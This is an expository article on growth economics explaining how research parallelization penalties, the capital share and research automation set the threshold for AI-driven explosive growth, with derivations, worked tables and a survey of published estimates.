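# How Parallelization Penalties Change the Conditions for Explosive Growth

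## The growth model and the penalty for researching in parallel

In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, with depressions and recoveries around the trend but no lasting acceleration. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change that by letting an economy build machines that do people's jobs. More output would pay for more of these machines, which would produce more output and also do research. Growth might then speed up year after year, which economists call explosive growth. Whether this happens depends partly on how well research can be divided among many researchers working at once. Ten teams that start on a problem together may make much less than ten times the progress of one, since some repeat each other's experiments and others wait for results they need. This loss is the parallelization penalty, which growth models represent with a single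 exponent.

### How an economy produces goods

The model has one equation for goods and another for ideas. The equation for goods is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. A is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, which economists measure by how much it multiplies the output from given inputs. The exponent α is the capital share. When capital rises by 1%, output rises by α%. In a competitive economy, α is also the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, which is about a third today.

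If α is one third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26% when the workforce and technology stay the same. Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that once workers are fully occupied running the machines they have, another machine adds little. These diminishing returns stop capital from driving growth by itself. Investment is a fraction of output, while wear and tear is a fraction of the capital stock. Because capital grows faster than output, wear and tear catches up with investment, and after that new machines only replace old ones.

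Capital does amplify growth from other sources. If A rises by 1%, output rises by 1%, part of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again by a smaller amount. Repeated rounds of this multiply the initial gain by 1/(1−α). If the capital share α is one third, technology that improves by 1% a year therefore raises output per person by 1.5% a year.

So lasting growth has to come from A. Ideas differ from machines because any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with the code of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same program once it has been written. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, gives the example of a chip maker that doubles its output by building a second, identical factory,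 which needs no new design. Doubling capital and labor thus doubles output even without new ideas, and any improvement in A raises output further. Income per person depends on capital per person but on the total stock of ideas. Copying and teaching an idea still take resources, but these count as ordinary inputs.

### The research equation

The first growth models built on this insight, around 1990, made the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of researchers, so growth should speed up as that number rises. According to Jones, the number of scientists and engineers in research across France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States grew more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. Yet growth in the United States stayed close to the 1.8% a year that it had averaged since 1870.

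Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed the equation for ideas to fit this record:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

R is research effort, which for now means the number of human researchers, and c is a constant that sets the units.

The parallelization exponent λ concerns effort at one moment. It is the percentage by which the pace of new ideas rises when research effort rises by 1%, with the technology level as it stands. Doubling R multiplies the pace by 2^λ, and below λ = 1 the shortfall grows with the size of the expansion:

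| λ | Pace with 2 times the researchers | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 5.6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |

At λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the number of researchers cuts the average researcher's contribution to a tenth of what it was. Jones expects λ to be below one because researchers duplicate each other's work, as when two firms race for the same patent. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also mentions that some experiments have to run one after another. The model does allow λ to be above one, however. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) cites an older argument that a larger population allows closer intellectual contact and finer specialization, which would make each researcher more productive.

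The difficulty exponent β is the percentage by which the growth rate of technology falls when A rises by 1% and research effort does not change. If β = 1, a research force that improves technology by 2% a year will improve it by 1% a year once A has doubled. If β = 3, the same force will improve it by only 0.25% a year. Jones finds a value of roughly 3 for the American economy, assuming λ = 1.

An economy can avoid much of the parallelization penalty by spreading research over more years, but it cannot avoid rising difficulty that way. At λ = 0.5, a hundred people working for one year produce 10 units of effective research, while one person working for a hundred years produces 100. Jones solves the equation for any history of research, and in the solution A depends only on its starting value and on the sum over time of R^λ. The penalty reduces each year's contribution before it enters the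 sum. Difficulty applies to the sum itself, so each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much effective research as the doubling before, whether the work takes a year or a century.

Many papers give the research equation for the yearly addition to A, c · R^λ · A^φ, rather than for A's growth rate. Dividing by A shows that the two forms are equivalent, with β = 1 − φ. A positive φ means that past discoveries help researchers add to the stock ("standing on shoulders"), and a negative φ means that the easy discoveries were made first ("fishing out"). φ and β can both be positive. At φ = 0.5, for example, old ideas make researchers better at finding new ones, but each further percentage gain in technology takes more work than the last. The models of around 1990 had φ = 1, so β = 0.

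### Steady growth with human researchers

Let the number of researchers grow at a rate n, which in the long run is the growth rate of the population. For technology to grow at a constant rate, R^λ and A^β have to rise in step. R^λ rises at λn a year, and A^β rises at β times the growth rate of A. Equating the two gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · n = rn

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, meaning the percentage by which technology is higher in the long run for each 1% of additional research effort. Technology growth tends toward the rate rn. When technology grows faster than this, research gets harder faster than rising effort can offset, so growth slows. When it grows more slowly, the reverse happens and growth speeds up.

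The formula no longer includes the size of the research force, so only its growth rate matters for long-run growth. A one-time expansion speeds up progress temporarily and leaves technology at a permanently higher level. For a given r, λ affects the size and duration of this temporary increase in growth. Suppose two economies have r = 1/3, one with λ = 1 and β = 3, the other with λ = 0.25 and β = 0.75, and the number of researchers in both grows by 1% a year. Doubling the research force eventually raises technology by 26% in either economy, compared with the path it was on. In the first, growth doubles at once, and by Jones's formula for such transitions the extra growth halves after about 41 years. In the second, growth rises by only 19% at first, and the extra growth takes about 244 years to halve. A heavy penalty with slowly rising difficulty therefore gives the same long-run growth as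 no penalty with steeply rising difficulty, but a sudden increase in researchers produces a smaller initial response that lasts much longer.

Jones applies the steady-state formula to the United States, with r at about one third and population growth at 1%, and gets long-run growth in living standards of 0.3% a year. Actual growth has been near 2% because more than four fifths of it since 1950 came from more years of schooling, a better match of people to jobs, and a rising share of the population in research, none of which can continue indefinitely.

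If the population is fixed (n = 0), R^λ stays constant while A^β keeps rising, so growth falls toward zero. At β = 3, a growth rate of 2% halves in about 17 years and is below 0.3% after a century, by which time A has reached about 1.9 times its starting level. Technology keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly. If the number of researchers shrinks, however, A has a ceiling. With β = 3, λ = 1, initial growth of 2% and researchers declining by 1% a year, A never exceeds about 1.9 times its starting level.

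### When output can produce researchers

So far, the number of researchers has come from outside the model. Capital is determined within it, because an economy that produces more can invest more in machines. An input is accumulable if its stock grows when more output is invested in it. Land is not accumulable, and neither are human workers today, since people in rich countries do not have more children when output rises. AI labor, meaning work that AI systems do, would be accumulable, because investment in chips, data centers and robots would increase it. The research force could then grow as fast as investment allowed, and better technology would increase that investment.

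Something similar has happened before, with people as the accumulable input. Kremer's model of the pre-industrial world adopts Thomas Malthus's assumption that population rises until income per person falls back to the level where births equal deaths. Better technology therefore raises population but not income per person. If α is now the exponent on labor, with land fixed, population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), the same multiplier that capital produced above. Kremer also assumes that every person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its level. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so population grows much faster than exponentially.

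The record fits this surprisingly well. In Kremer's figures, world population was about 4 million in 10,000 B.C. and growing by 0.0045% a year. Population and its growth rate then rose together, to 170 million and 0.056% around the year 1, 900 million and 0.58% in 1800, and 3 billion and 2% in 1960. The early numbers rest on archaeology and are guesses to some degree, though Kremer argues that random errors in them would tend to hide the relationship. The data are harder to explain if technology sped up by itself and population followed. Each doubling of A would then have to make technology grow about eight times as fast, but technology roughly doubled after the Second World War with no such jump in growth.

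Kremer's simplest version has λ = 1 and β = 0. With the full research equation, population growth is proportional to population raised to the power λ − (1−α)β, so both the penalty and rising difficulty weaken the acceleration. They don't necessarily end it. With λ = β = 1 and a labor exponent α of two thirds, the power is still two thirds. Since the historical power is close to one, Kremer infers that λ was about one or higher, and by adding modern growth rates gets λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. That would mean there was no parallelization penalty. The calculation is rough, uses round numbers, and assumes that the same exponents held for stone tools and for industrial laboratories, but it counts against the view that a heavy penalty is a permanent feature of research.

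The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, which Davidson dates to around 1880. Growth in the leading economies then settled at a roughly constant rate. Davidson argues that AI could close the loop again, with more ideas leading to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas. The analogy shows that such a loop can accelerate, but the strength of the AI loop depends on its own exponents. Trammell and Korinek reduce the question to an inequality that combines the returns to research with the capital share.

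### Fading, steady and explosive growth

Suppose that, with all feedbacks included, the growth rate of technology changes by ε percent whenever A rises by 1%. If ε is negative, growth fades, as with a fixed human research force, where ε = −β. If ε is exactly zero, growth is exponential. This is a knife-edge condition, since growth behaves differently on either side of zero. Steady growth requires it unless something outside the feedback loop sustains growth. A growing population does this, so steady growth at rn doesn't require ε to be exactly zero.

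If ε is positive, growth is explosive in the mathematical sense, meaning that its rate keeps rising without limit. Under this rule the path is hyperbolic, and A becomes infinite after a time equal to 1/(ε × the initial growth rate). With ε = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, that takes 100 years. Output can also grow explosively without becoming infinite at any date. Trammell and Korinek show that this happens if technology improves at a constant rate while machines do all the work of production, in which case the growth rate of output itself grows exponentially.

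Kremer recalls that in 1960 three engineers fitted a hyperbola to world population and extrapolated it, presumably in jest, to infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Nobody expects infinite output. When a model implies it, some limit missing from the equations will take effect first. Jones considers one such limit, a best possible idea beyond which A cannot rise. A fully automated economy would reach it in finite time and then grow exponentially by building more machines.

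Davidson uses "explosive" differently, to mean growth in world output of more than 30% a year, which doubles output in under three years. An economy can meet either definition without meeting the other. With a capital share of 0.95, the multiplier 1/(1−α) is 20, so if technology improves by a steady 2% a year, output grows by 40% a year. That exceeds Davidson's threshold, but growth is not accelerating. If output grows at the same rate as A, the hyperbolic path that starts at 2% growth stays below 30% for the first 93 of its 100 years.

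## How the penalty and the capital share set the threshold

AI systems can enter the growth model in two places. When they make goods, they raise the capital share α, because α covers every input that an economy can build from its own output. When they do research, they supply part of the research effort. The research automation share κ measures that part, from 0 if people do all the research to 1 if machines do. The two equations become

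Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

growth rate of A = c · (K^κ · S^(1−κ))^λ · A^(−β)

K now stands for all accumulable inputs, including chips and robots as well as buildings and tools. L is the number of people who make goods, and S is the number who do research. λ applies to the combined effort, so machines and people face the same parallelization penalty in this model.

Economists who disagree about explosive growth can still agree on what these equations imply. They dispute the size of the exponents and whether research follows an equation of this form.

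### One improvement, followed around the loop

Suppose first that L and S are fixed. With a constant saving rate, capital settles at a constant ratio to output, so K is proportional to A · K^α. Solving for K makes it proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), which is the multiplier that capital adds to any technological improvement. Trammell and Korinek substitute this into the research equation. With ∝ for "is proportional to", the result is

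growth rate of A ∝ A^(λκ/(1−α) − β)

Only technology remains on the right side. Growth explodes if its exponent, ε, is positive, which requires λκ/(1−α) to exceed β. Dividing both sides by β and writing r for λ/β turns this into a condition on a single number, the loop gain:

G = rκ/(1−α)

Growth explodes if the loop gain, G, is above one. It is exponential if G is exactly one, even with a fixed population, and fades if G is below one unless something outside the loop sustains it. The loop gain is related to ε by ε = β(G − 1).

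Tracing a single improvement around the loop shows why one is the dividing line. With returns to research of r = 1/3, fully automated research (κ = 1) and a capital share of 0.4, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1.67%. Research effort rises by the same 1.67%, which improves technology by a third as much, or another 0.56%. The next round adds 0.31%, the one after that 0.17%, and the total, including the original 1%, converges to 2.25%. With a capital share of 0.7, the same 1% leads to further improvements of 1.11%, then 1.23%, then 1.37%, and the total grows without limit.

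The penalty affects G only through r. If λ falls by a tenth while β stays the same, G falls by a tenth. If λ and β fall by the same proportion, the threshold does not change, but the economy approaches its long-run path at a different speed.

When G is below one and the population is constant, automation slows the decline in the growth rate but does not prevent it. At β = 3, a growth rate of 2% halves in 17 years without automation. Full research automation lengthens this to about 38 years at a capital share of 0.4, and to 350 years at 0.65. In these cases, technology grows as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential.

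### Steady growth below the threshold

Now let L and S both grow at the rate n, and call the growth rate of technology g. Output grows at g plus α times the growth rate of capital plus (1−α)n. Since capital keeps pace with output in the long run, both grow at g/(1−α) + n. Research effort is part machine and part human, and its growth rate works out as κg/(1−α) + n. In a steady state technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so

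g = r · (κg/(1−α) + n) = Gg + rn

and therefore

g = rn/(1 − G)

Without automation in research, G is zero and the formula gives rn, the rate that a growing number of human researchers can sustain. The loop multiplies this rate by 1/(1−G), just as it multiplied the single improvement above. Population growth still matters when machines do all the research, because producing goods requires people and the output pays for the machines.

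With r = 1/3 and κ = 1, the formula gives these rates:

| Capital share α | Loop gain G | Growth of technology | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.75n | 1.25n |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | n | 2n |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 2n | 5n |
| 0.65 | 0.95 | 7n | 20n |
| 0.7 | 1.11 | explodes | explodes |

If people did all the research, technology would grow at n/3 in every row. Automation roughly doubles that rate at a capital share of 0.4 and multiplies it by 21 at 0.65. With population growth of 1% a year, output per person in the 0.65 case would grow by 20% a year without accelerating.

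Near the threshold, small errors in the exponents change the growth rate a lot. In the row for 0.65, lowering r from 0.33 to 0.30, as a slightly heavier penalty would, cuts steady technology growth from 7n to 2.1n. Nobody knows r to within a tenth, so an economy close to the threshold could have almost any long-run growth rate.

### Full research automation: α + r above one

When machines do all the research, κ equals one and the condition for an explosion is r/(1−α) > 1, or

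α + r > 1

This can be understood in terms of returns to scale. If all accumulable inputs double, in both goods production and research, the additional capital alone multiplies output by 2^α. The additional research effort eventually multiplies technology, and therefore output, by 2^r. Together they multiply output by 2^(α+r), so output more than doubles if α + r is above one. The economy can then invest more than twice as much as before, and the next doubling comes sooner. Davidson calls this increasing returns to accumulable inputs and thinks it caused growth to accelerate over the past 10,000 years.

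The same condition applies in Kremer's model of the pre-industrial world, where people were the accumulable input. Population growth speeds up if λ − (1−α)β is positive, which happens exactly when r exceeds 1−α.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write the condition as r + d > 1, where d is the exponent on all accumulable inputs and so corresponds to α. They get there by a different route. In their model a fixed share of output pays for research directly, so research effort moves with output itself and does not wait for the stock of machines to build up. The growth rate of output is then the sum of a contribution from technology, proportional to Y^λ · A^(−β), and a contribution from capital, proportional to A^(1/α) · Y^(1−1/α). A higher A lowers the contribution from technology and raises the one from capital. Erdil and Besiroglu use the fact that a weighted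 average of two positive numbers is never smaller than their weighted geometric mean, and they choose the weights so that A cancels. This leaves a lower bound that depends on output alone:

growth rate of Y ≥ constant · Y^((α + r − 1)/(α + 1/β))

If α + r is above one, the exponent is positive, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

An earlier argument in their appendix is valid but misses the threshold. It keeps technology in a fixed ratio to the other inputs as the economy grows, and it guarantees an explosion only if r is above one half, even when goods production needs no human labor. The estimate of r they use for the United States is 0.32, so this argument cannot determine whether growth would explode. Letting technology and capital grow at different rates lowers the requirement to α above 0.68.

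*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), describes the explosion in Davidson's and in Erdil and Besiroglu's models as "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics". The criticism is fair for models with fixed technology, where capital can sustain steady growth only if the capital share α is exactly one, and growth stops if it is any lower. If technology improves, α doesn't need an exact value. At r = 1/3, any capital share above two thirds is enough for explosive growth. The boundary is still sharp in the mathematics, but an economy just below it would already be growing many times faster than any rich country does today.

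### When machines can do all the work of production

As α approaches one, the multiplier 1/(1−α) grows without limit, and G grows with it. At α = 1, any positive λ is enough for an explosion, as long as machines do some of the research.

This happens because capital no longer has diminishing returns. Output is proportional to A · K, so with a saving rate s and depreciation rate δ, capital grows at the rate sA − δ, which rises with the level of technology A. If technology improved by a steady 1% a year, capital's growth rate would rise every year, and K would eventually outgrow any exponential. So would K^(λκ), even with λ at 0.01, and it would eventually overtake A^β for any β. Under these assumptions, technology therefore has to accelerate rather than improve at a steady rate, however badly research parallelizes and however fast ideas become harder to find.

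Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, points out that this result follows from the work he was reviewing, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, although the chapter never quite states it. The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguishes a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose α = 1 and λ = 0, so that additional research effort achieves nothing. Technology then improves ever more slowly but has no ceiling, so sA keeps rising and growth still accelerates without limit, which is a Type I explosion. If λ is positive, the explosion is Type II. At α = 1 the penalty can therefore determine which type of explosion occurs, but it cannot prevent one.

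With a capital share below one, the penalty can make the difference between explosion and steady growth. Rearranging the condition shows that λ has to exceed β(1−α)/κ. For β = 3 and full research automation, the requirement is:

| Capital share α | λ has to exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, an explosion would require researchers to be more productive the more of them there are. In the row for 0.95, an explosion is possible even with a severe penalty, under which a hundred times the research effort only doubles the pace of new ideas. Trammell and Korinek regard a capital share of about 0.95 as the natural upper limit if AI could do every job, since the rest would go to land and other natural resources. The penalty therefore matters most if AI takes over research while people remain important in making goods.

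### The proof that output becomes infinite

The derivation of G assumes that capital keeps a constant ratio to output, which is true only when growth is steady. When growth speeds up, capital lags behind output because it was built up through investment in earlier years, when output was lower. With a saving rate of 24% and depreciation of 5% a year, the capital stock is worth three years of output if the economy grows by 3% a year, but only about eight months of output if it grows by 30%. This lag weakens the loop just when it is supposed to take off, so the threshold needs a proof that allows for the lag.

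The proof starts from the yearly changes in capital and technology, with the number of people fixed:

dK/dt = s · A · K^α · L^(1−α) − δK

dA/dt = c · K^(λκ) · A^(1−β)

Each variable appears in the equation for its own change, which makes the pair hard to solve. The remedy is to track suitable powers of the two variables, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^β. Differentiating k brings in a factor K^(−α), which cancels K^α, and differentiating a cancels A^(1−β) in the same way. The equations become

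dk/dt = c₁ · a^p − (1−α)δk, with p = 1/β

da/dt = c₂ · k^q, with q = λκ/(1−α)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Apart from wear and tear, k now changes only because of a, and a changes only because of k. Multiplying p by q gives λκ/(β(1−α)), which is the loop gain G.

Leave wear and tear aside for a moment and divide the equation for k by the equation for a. Time drops out, and what remains is k^q dk = (c₁/c₂) · a^p da. Integrating both sides shows that, once the starting values no longer matter, k^(q+1) is proportional to a^(p+1). In other words, k grows as a^((p+1)/(q+1)). Putting this into the equation for a gives an inequality in a alone. For a large enough and some positive constant C,

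da/dt ≥ C · a^η, with η = q(p+1)/(q+1)

The exponent η is above one exactly when q(p+1) > q+1. Subtracting q from both sides gives pq > 1, or G > 1.

If da/dt equals C · a^η, each doubling of a takes 2^(1−η) times as long as the one before. When η > 1, the doublings shorten by a constant factor, so a becomes infinite in finite time. For example, when η = 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first. Setting α, β and λκ all to one half gives η = 1.5, since p is then 2, q is 1 and G is 2. When η = 1, all doublings take equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. When η < 1, the doublings take longer and longer, so a never becomes infinite.

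Wear and tear does not move the threshold. It subtracts an amount proportional to k, which grows as a^((p+1)/(q+1)), while investment adds an amount that grows as a^p. The power on investment is larger exactly when pq is above one, so above the threshold investment grows faster than wear and tear. Capital's lag behind output makes the approach to infinity slower than it would be with a constant ratio of capital to output, but the condition is still G > 1.

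### How economists came by the proof

The threshold was stated before it was correctly proved. Aghion and colleagues presented the model as the third of four examples of how AI could lead to a singularity, by which they meant infinite output in finite time. They interpreted α as the share of tasks in goods production that machines do, and the exponent on capital in the research equation as the corresponding share in research. They pointed out that both shares can be below one, so an explosion would not require AI to take over every task.

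Their proof multiplied the growth rate of capital by the growth rate of technology. It assumed that technology grew faster and used this to replace K with A in a chain of inequalities. The proof concluded that the growth rate of technology exceeded A^((G−1)/2), but the last step of the chain was wrong. The opposite case, with capital growing faster, was supposed to work the same way.

An example shows why the method cannot work in general. Suppose α = 0.75, β = 3 and λκ = 0.9, so that G is 1.2. The product of the two growth rates is then proportional to K^0.65 · A^(−2). On the explosive path, capital grows much faster than technology, roughly as A^3.5, so the product rises. But the proof uses only the fact that K eventually exceeds A. Replacing A with K gives a lower bound of K^(−1.35), which falls toward zero and therefore does not establish acceleration. The method fails because the true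 condition depends on a product of exponents, and multiplying growth rates only adds exponents.

Philip Trammell found the error while reviewing the chapter. By his count, the authors had already corrected five mistakes in the copy on one of their websites, and he found five more, none of which overturned the main conclusions. He also wrote a correct proof, which the authors adopted, but it was more complicated than the chapter's few lines. Charles Jones, one of the authors, suspected that a cleaner proof existed and regularly tested new AI models on the problem. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) published the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro gave him on December 13, 2025, and added that he wished he had thought of it himself in 2017.

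The proof above comes from that answer. Jones's prompt gave the two equations and stated that a singularity occurs when the loop gain is above one, so the model had to show why. Its derivation is slightly longer than the proof above because it differentiates the equation for *a* again, where dividing one equation by the other gives the same relation. When asked how anyone could have guessed the change of variables, the model answered that each equation is a Bernoulli equation if the other variable is taken as given, and that a standard substitution makes such equations linear.

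### The same condition in other symbols

Papers on this subject use the same few Greek letters for different things:

| Quantity | Aghion and colleagues | Trammell and Korinek | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (α) | α | α | β in the main text, d in the appendix |
| Exponent on accumulable inputs in research (λκ) | β | ξ | λ |
| Difficulty exponent (β) | 1 − φ | β | φ |
| Condition for an explosion | σβ/((1−α)(1−φ)) > 1 | ξ/(1−α) > β | λ/φ + β > 1, or r + d > 1 |

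In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the parallelization penalty for machine research affects the threshold through β, the exponent on capital. Their λ represents the penalty only for human researchers, whose number they hold fixed, and it does not appear in their condition for explosive growth. They suggest that β is simply the share of research tasks that machines do. In that case, β equals one under full automation, and the penalty disappears from the model. To keep it, one has to multiply that share by the parallelization exponent.

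Their σ deals with another source of confusion, the unit of technology. They let output be proportional to A^σ, because A need not measure how much technology multiplies output. Many economists instead measure how much technology multiplies the effectiveness of labor, so that

Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1−α)

and σ equals 1−α. With a capital share of one third, technology that multiplies output by 1% more each year then counts as improving by 1.5% a year. The history of research effort and output is the same, but the difficulty exponent for that history changes from 3 to 2, and the returns to research from 1/3 to 1/2.

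The loop gain doesn't depend on this choice as long as the formula matches the unit. Under full research automation, if technology is measured by its effect on output, r = 1/3 and G = (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. If it is measured by its effect on labor, r = 1/2 and the factor σ cancels the 1−α in the denominator, so G = r = 0.5. Putting the labor-based value of 1/2 into rκ/(1−α) would count the contribution of capital twice and give 0.75. An estimate of β or r is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of technology it uses.

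### A constant saving rate and constant exponents

The derivation holds the saving rate constant, along with several other things that a transformation of the economy might change. Seth Benzell, who wrote the other review in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a collection of evaluations of the chapter, considers this assumption poorly grounded. In his models, young people save from their wages and old people spend what they own, so automation reduces saving by shifting income from the young to the old. In some cases, output ends up lower than before.

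A one-time fall in saving changes the constant c₁ in the proof but not the threshold. The threshold moves only if the saving rate keeps falling as the economy grows. Near G = 1, a small decline would be enough. If the saving rate drops by 0.05% for every 1% rise in output, a tenfold increase in output takes it from 24% to 21%. At α = 0.7 and r = 1/3, this lowers the loop gain from 1.11 to 0.95.

There are reasons to doubt that saving would behave like this. In the model, labor keeps the share 1−α of income, so Benzell's mechanism should end once automation stops advancing. For the case α = 1, Trammell and Korinek show that investors who respond to returns in the standard way would not cut saving fast enough to stop the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu add that an explosion requires only that some feasible saving rule would produce one, since an economy without severe market failures should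 do at least as well as it would under that rule.

Assuming that the exponents stay constant is a stronger assumption. Both equations have the Cobb–Douglas form, which raises each input to a fixed exponent and multiplies the results. Capital then earns the same share of income however plentiful it becomes, and enough machines can make up for almost any shortage of people. Davidson finds that this form describes the past century of growth fairly well, but a world with vastly more machines per person would be far outside the range of that evidence.

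If machines and people are poorer substitutes than the form assumes, the tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks as machines multiply. A growing share of income goes to those tasks, which lowers α and κ, and therefore G. Aghion and colleagues conclude that an explosion in this case requires automating all tasks, not just most of them. Jones and Tonetti use the more general form, with adjustable substitution, in their simulations of AI and growth.

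Even so, a loop gain that will eventually fall below one can stay above it for a long time. In Trammell and Korinek's example, natural resources come to limit production, but growth keeps accelerating until their share of income has risen far enough to bring the gain below one. Fast automation can also prevent bottlenecks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy where tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If tasks become automatable faster than firms can build machines to do them, people still do some work that machines could do. Each additional machine then replaces a person, who moves to a task that still needs one. While this lasts, capital has no diminishing returns and the economy behaves as if α were one, even though machines cannot yet do every task.

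## The case that automating both production and research leads to an explosion

AI that could do people's jobs would automate production as well as research. The capital share α and the research automation share κ would then rise together, which would steeply increase the loop gain G = rκ/(1−α). The parallelization penalty lowers r, so an explosion requires more automation. Davidson argues, as do Erdil and Besiroglu, that the penalty seldom does more than raise this requirement. Once machines do nearly everything, only a very severe penalty could keep G below one.

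### Today's economy and a fully automated one

To make the test a hard one, Davidson adds a fixed input to the model of Aghion and colleagues. It can stand for land or for the constant supply of energy from the sun, and because of it, doubling all the machines and people less than doubles output. He gives machines the same exponent in research as in goods production, so that κ = α. He also leaves out the parallelization penalty and takes a difficulty exponent β of 3 from a 2020 study of American research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Growth then explodes if

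α/(1−α) > 3

Today's economy fails this test by a wide margin. Capital earns about 40% of income in the data Davidson uses, which makes the left side 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. That figure overstates the feedback, because machines play a smaller part in research than in production. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) put the exponent on capital in research at only 0.1. With their value of 3.4 for β, the loop gain is about 0.05.

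The two sides are equal at a capital share of 0.75, and any higher share leads to an explosion. In 2021, Davidson thought the economy was unlikely to reach a share that high within a couple of decades on current trends but could do so by the end of the century.

Full automation is a different case, because machines take over the exponents that used to belong to people. If the fixed input keeps an exponent of 0.1, machines have 0.9 in both sectors, and the comparison is 9 against 3. The same formula shows how low the returns to research could fall before the explosion disappears:

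| Capital share in goods and research | α/(1−α) | Loop gain G at r = 1/3 | r has to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 6.3 | 0.05 |

At a capital share of 0.75, even a slight penalty prevents the explosion. At 0.9, r can fall to a third of Davidson's value before that happens. If β stays at 3, that means λ = 0.33, so ten times as many researchers produce new ideas only 2.2 times as fast. Davidson finds a similar margin in a model by David Roodman, in which output pays for research directly. With a fixed input of 0.1, growth in that model accelerates for any β below 10, and estimates from American data are about 4.

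Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at a lower threshold, a capital share of 0.68, from nearly the same evidence. Their r of 0.32 also comes from Bloom and colleagues. The thresholds differ mostly because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that machines do all of the research, whereas Davidson leaves some of it to people and fixed inputs. With r = 0.32, Davidson's version would need a capital share of 0.76. So an economy with fully automated research can leave up to 32% of goods production to land and people and still reach the threshold, while one that automates both sectors to the same degree can leave only 24%.

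Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.68 an easy threshold to meet. Since adding an exact copy of a factory and its workers should double output, the exponents on all physical inputs should add up to one. Measured returns to labor and capital together are well above 0.68 in today's economies. If AI labor could replace all human labor, the capital share would rise to this combined figure, apart from the effect of any scarcity that appears only in a much larger economy.

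Davidson puts limited weight on the exact figure of 0.75 because it depends on the Cobb–Douglas form. In a more general model, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace people with machines. If it is above one, a large enough stock of machines can replace people entirely. When this holds in both goods production and research, the exponents on machines approach 0.9 and Davidson's comparison of 9 against 3 applies. When it holds only in goods production, the need for human researchers limits technological progress, and the fixed input is enough to prevent an explosion.

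### Land, energy and the time it takes to build

If AI could do every job, land and natural resources would still keep α below one. How much they slow growth depends on where new technology comes from. If they receive 5% of income, the capital share α is 0.95, which is Trammell and Korinek's upper limit. In that case, if technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model, output grows 20 times as fast as technology but does not accelerate. If machines also do the research, growth explodes whenever r is above 0.05, less than a sixth of Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate.

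Davidson's example of steady growth has a fixed share of 10% and technology that improves only the machines. Output then grows nine times as fast as technology. He also cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the productivity of computers doubles every two years. When computers take over all human labor, growth in that model rises from 4.3% to 45% a year.

These examples hold land's share of income constant. If machines are a poor substitute for land, that share rises as land becomes scarce, and α falls. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore compare the physical amounts of energy and land available with the amounts in use. By their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. This leaves room for output to grow about a hundredfold,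 even if the economy never uses energy or land more efficiently. Land and energy would eventually end an explosion, but a hundredfold expansion allows about 18 years of growth at 30% a year, a rate Davidson would call explosive.

Power plants and factories also take time to build. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with single years near 15%, and Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling this peak is plausible when AI can help with construction. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as FAI's essay points out, China was catching up from a much lower base and could copy technology and methods that already existed elsewhere.

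Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to roughly estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth rates have risen by a factor of about 30 since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. A statistical rule for events with such a short record gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rises tenfold. They choose a substantially lower probability because today's returns to labor and capital are so far above their threshold. Since the estimate relies on a single past event, it mostly shows that history does not rule out a new bottleneck.

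Doubts like these keep estimates of the overall odds well below what the equations alone would imply. Davidson sees a more than one-third chance that AI able to replace human workers would lead to explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Rapid growth without new ideas

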